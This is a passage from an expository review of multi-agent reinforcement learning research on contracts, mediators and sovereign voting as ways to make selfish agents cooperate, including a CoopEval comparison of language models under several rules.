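*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies contracts of this kind, which one agent proposes and which take effect only if all the others accept. It proves that if the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the group its highest possible total reward. The folk theorem, by contrast, allows both good and bad equilibria. Voluntary gifts can't achieve this, because an agent can keep its points after the other has cooperated. A contract commits the payer beforehand, unlike the rewards that agents learned to give one another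 in Cleanup.

The gains may be very unequal. A contract can include a fee for signing, so in the example above, the proposer could demand almost 2 points from its partner. The partner would still sign, because it would keep slightly more than the 1 point it expects without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues also show that the guarantee can fail if more than one agent can propose contracts.

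In their experiments, groups of two, four and eight selfish agents used contracts to reach full cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents without contracts, and agents that could only give gifts, ended up defecting. In Cleanup, the contract set a reward of up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste an agent removed, and the other agents together supplied those points. Ordinary reinforcement learning had difficulty finding good contracts there with four or eight agents, probably because the proposer had to judge contracts before anyone had learned how to respond to them.

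Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split the training in two. For the first nine-tenths, the agents played under randomly chosen contracts and learned what each contract was worth to them. They then stopped changing how they played and learned only which contracts to propose and accept. In Cleanup, groups trained this way earned at least as much as a single controller trained to choose every agent's moves. But the researchers had already decided what the contract would pay for, so the agents settled only the amount.

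### Mediators and sovereigns

A mediator plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so players can delegate without risking being exploited for cooperating first. A player that delegates gets 3 if its co-player also delegates, 1 if the co-player defects and 4 if the co-player cooperates. Defecting earns 1, 1 and 4 in the same cases, so delegating is never worse than defecting.

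In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained two selfish agents alongside a mediator to which they could delegate their actions. The agents delegated about 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate almost only when both had delegated. Agents trained without a mediator cooperated less than 1% of the time.

Free-riding is harder to prevent in larger groups. Suppose three players can each contribute 1 point to a pot that doubles and is then divided equally. If all three delegate and the mediator contributes for them, each gains 1 point. If only two delegate and the mediator still contributes for both, they each gain 1/3 and the third player gains 4/3, so the third player is better off not delegating.

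Ivanov and colleagues solved this by training the mediator under two constraints. Agents that delegate must do at least as well as they would by leaving, and outsiders must do no better than they would by joining. When only two of three players delegate, the best mediator that meets these constraints contributes for each of them with probability 0.75. The outsider then earns 1 point on average, the same as it would by joining. The trained mediator contributed with probability 0.77.

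With ten players, the group's reward was 0.005 with an unconstrained mediator and 0.827 with a constrained one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constrained mediator in effect punishes free-riders by cooperating less. This lowers the reward of the agents that delegated, but none of them can avoid the loss while still delegating, which removes much of the second-order problem.

Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, let agents cede power to a sovereign, an idea from Thomas Hobbes. Four Q-learners shared a small grid, where each could farm its own land or invade its neighbours'. An invader gained 10 points and its victim lost 25. The agents voted regularly on whether to defer to the sovereign, and if a majority agreed, all four had to stay on their own land until the next vote.

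Invasions fell to zero, but the agents received a bonus when a vote succeeded, and each learned from the others' experiences as if they were its own. Ordinary Q-learners with the same vote used it inconsistently, but they did not learn from the bonus, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have behaved with the same incentives. The dilemma may also have been mild, since Long estimates that two cooperative agents earned 0.459 each and two defecting agents 0.455.

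### The same agents under different rules

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues also used their six selfishly instructed language models to compare several of these rules. For contracts and mediators, the models wrote the proposals themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, averaged over four social dilemmas. The last column shows the result after a simulated process in which the more successful models became more common:

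| Rule | Share of possible gain | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, no added rule | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' records and those of their earlier partners | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, with partners' records only | 32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Extra information about partners again hurt cooperation more than it helped. Under the reputation rules, the models even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet.

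Contracts worked well partly because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. Weaker models could vote for it and then had an easy choice. Mediators were harder for them to use. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

### What the designers have to supply

One could object that these rules solve the problem by assuming an enforcer, reliable records or the freedom to leave a bad partner. The trained agents did get a lot from their designers:

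| Rule | What the designers supplied | What the selfish agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive punishment | A formula for when and how severely to punish | To avoid fines |
| Partner choice | True records, and no right to refuse a partner | Whom to choose, and tit-for-tat |
| Contracts | Enforcement, and the condition for payment | How much to offer, whether to sign and how to play |
| Mediator | A mediator that keeps its word and serves its members | To delegate |
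| Sovereign | A binding vote, bonuses and shared learning | To vote for the sovereign |

The objection is strongest for contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues changed the agents' rewards directly once a contract was in force, so the agents could not break it. In the Diplomacy experiments, by contrast, agents that could break their deals often profited from doing so. A mediator also needs everyone's trust, although Ivanov and colleagues suggest that cryptography might replace it.

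Records are easier to provide, but agents can manipulate them. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that an agent judged only by its last move could occasionally cooperate to attract partners and then exploit them. Anastassacos and colleagues did not test for this.

The freedom to leave lets agents avoid defectors when they choose partners, but it weakens a mediator. In a ten-turn game with three players, the constrained mediator achieved a reward of 0.478 when agents could leave after every turn, and 0.986 when they had to commit for the whole game.

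Still, these assumptions don't guarantee cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, under the rules they tested, everyone defecting and rejecting any contract remains an equilibrium. The agents could therefore have kept defecting, and ordinary learners that could punish or vote for a sovereign often did. Selfish agents that learned to choose partners, sign contracts or delegate did so because it earned them more, without any bonus for using the rule.
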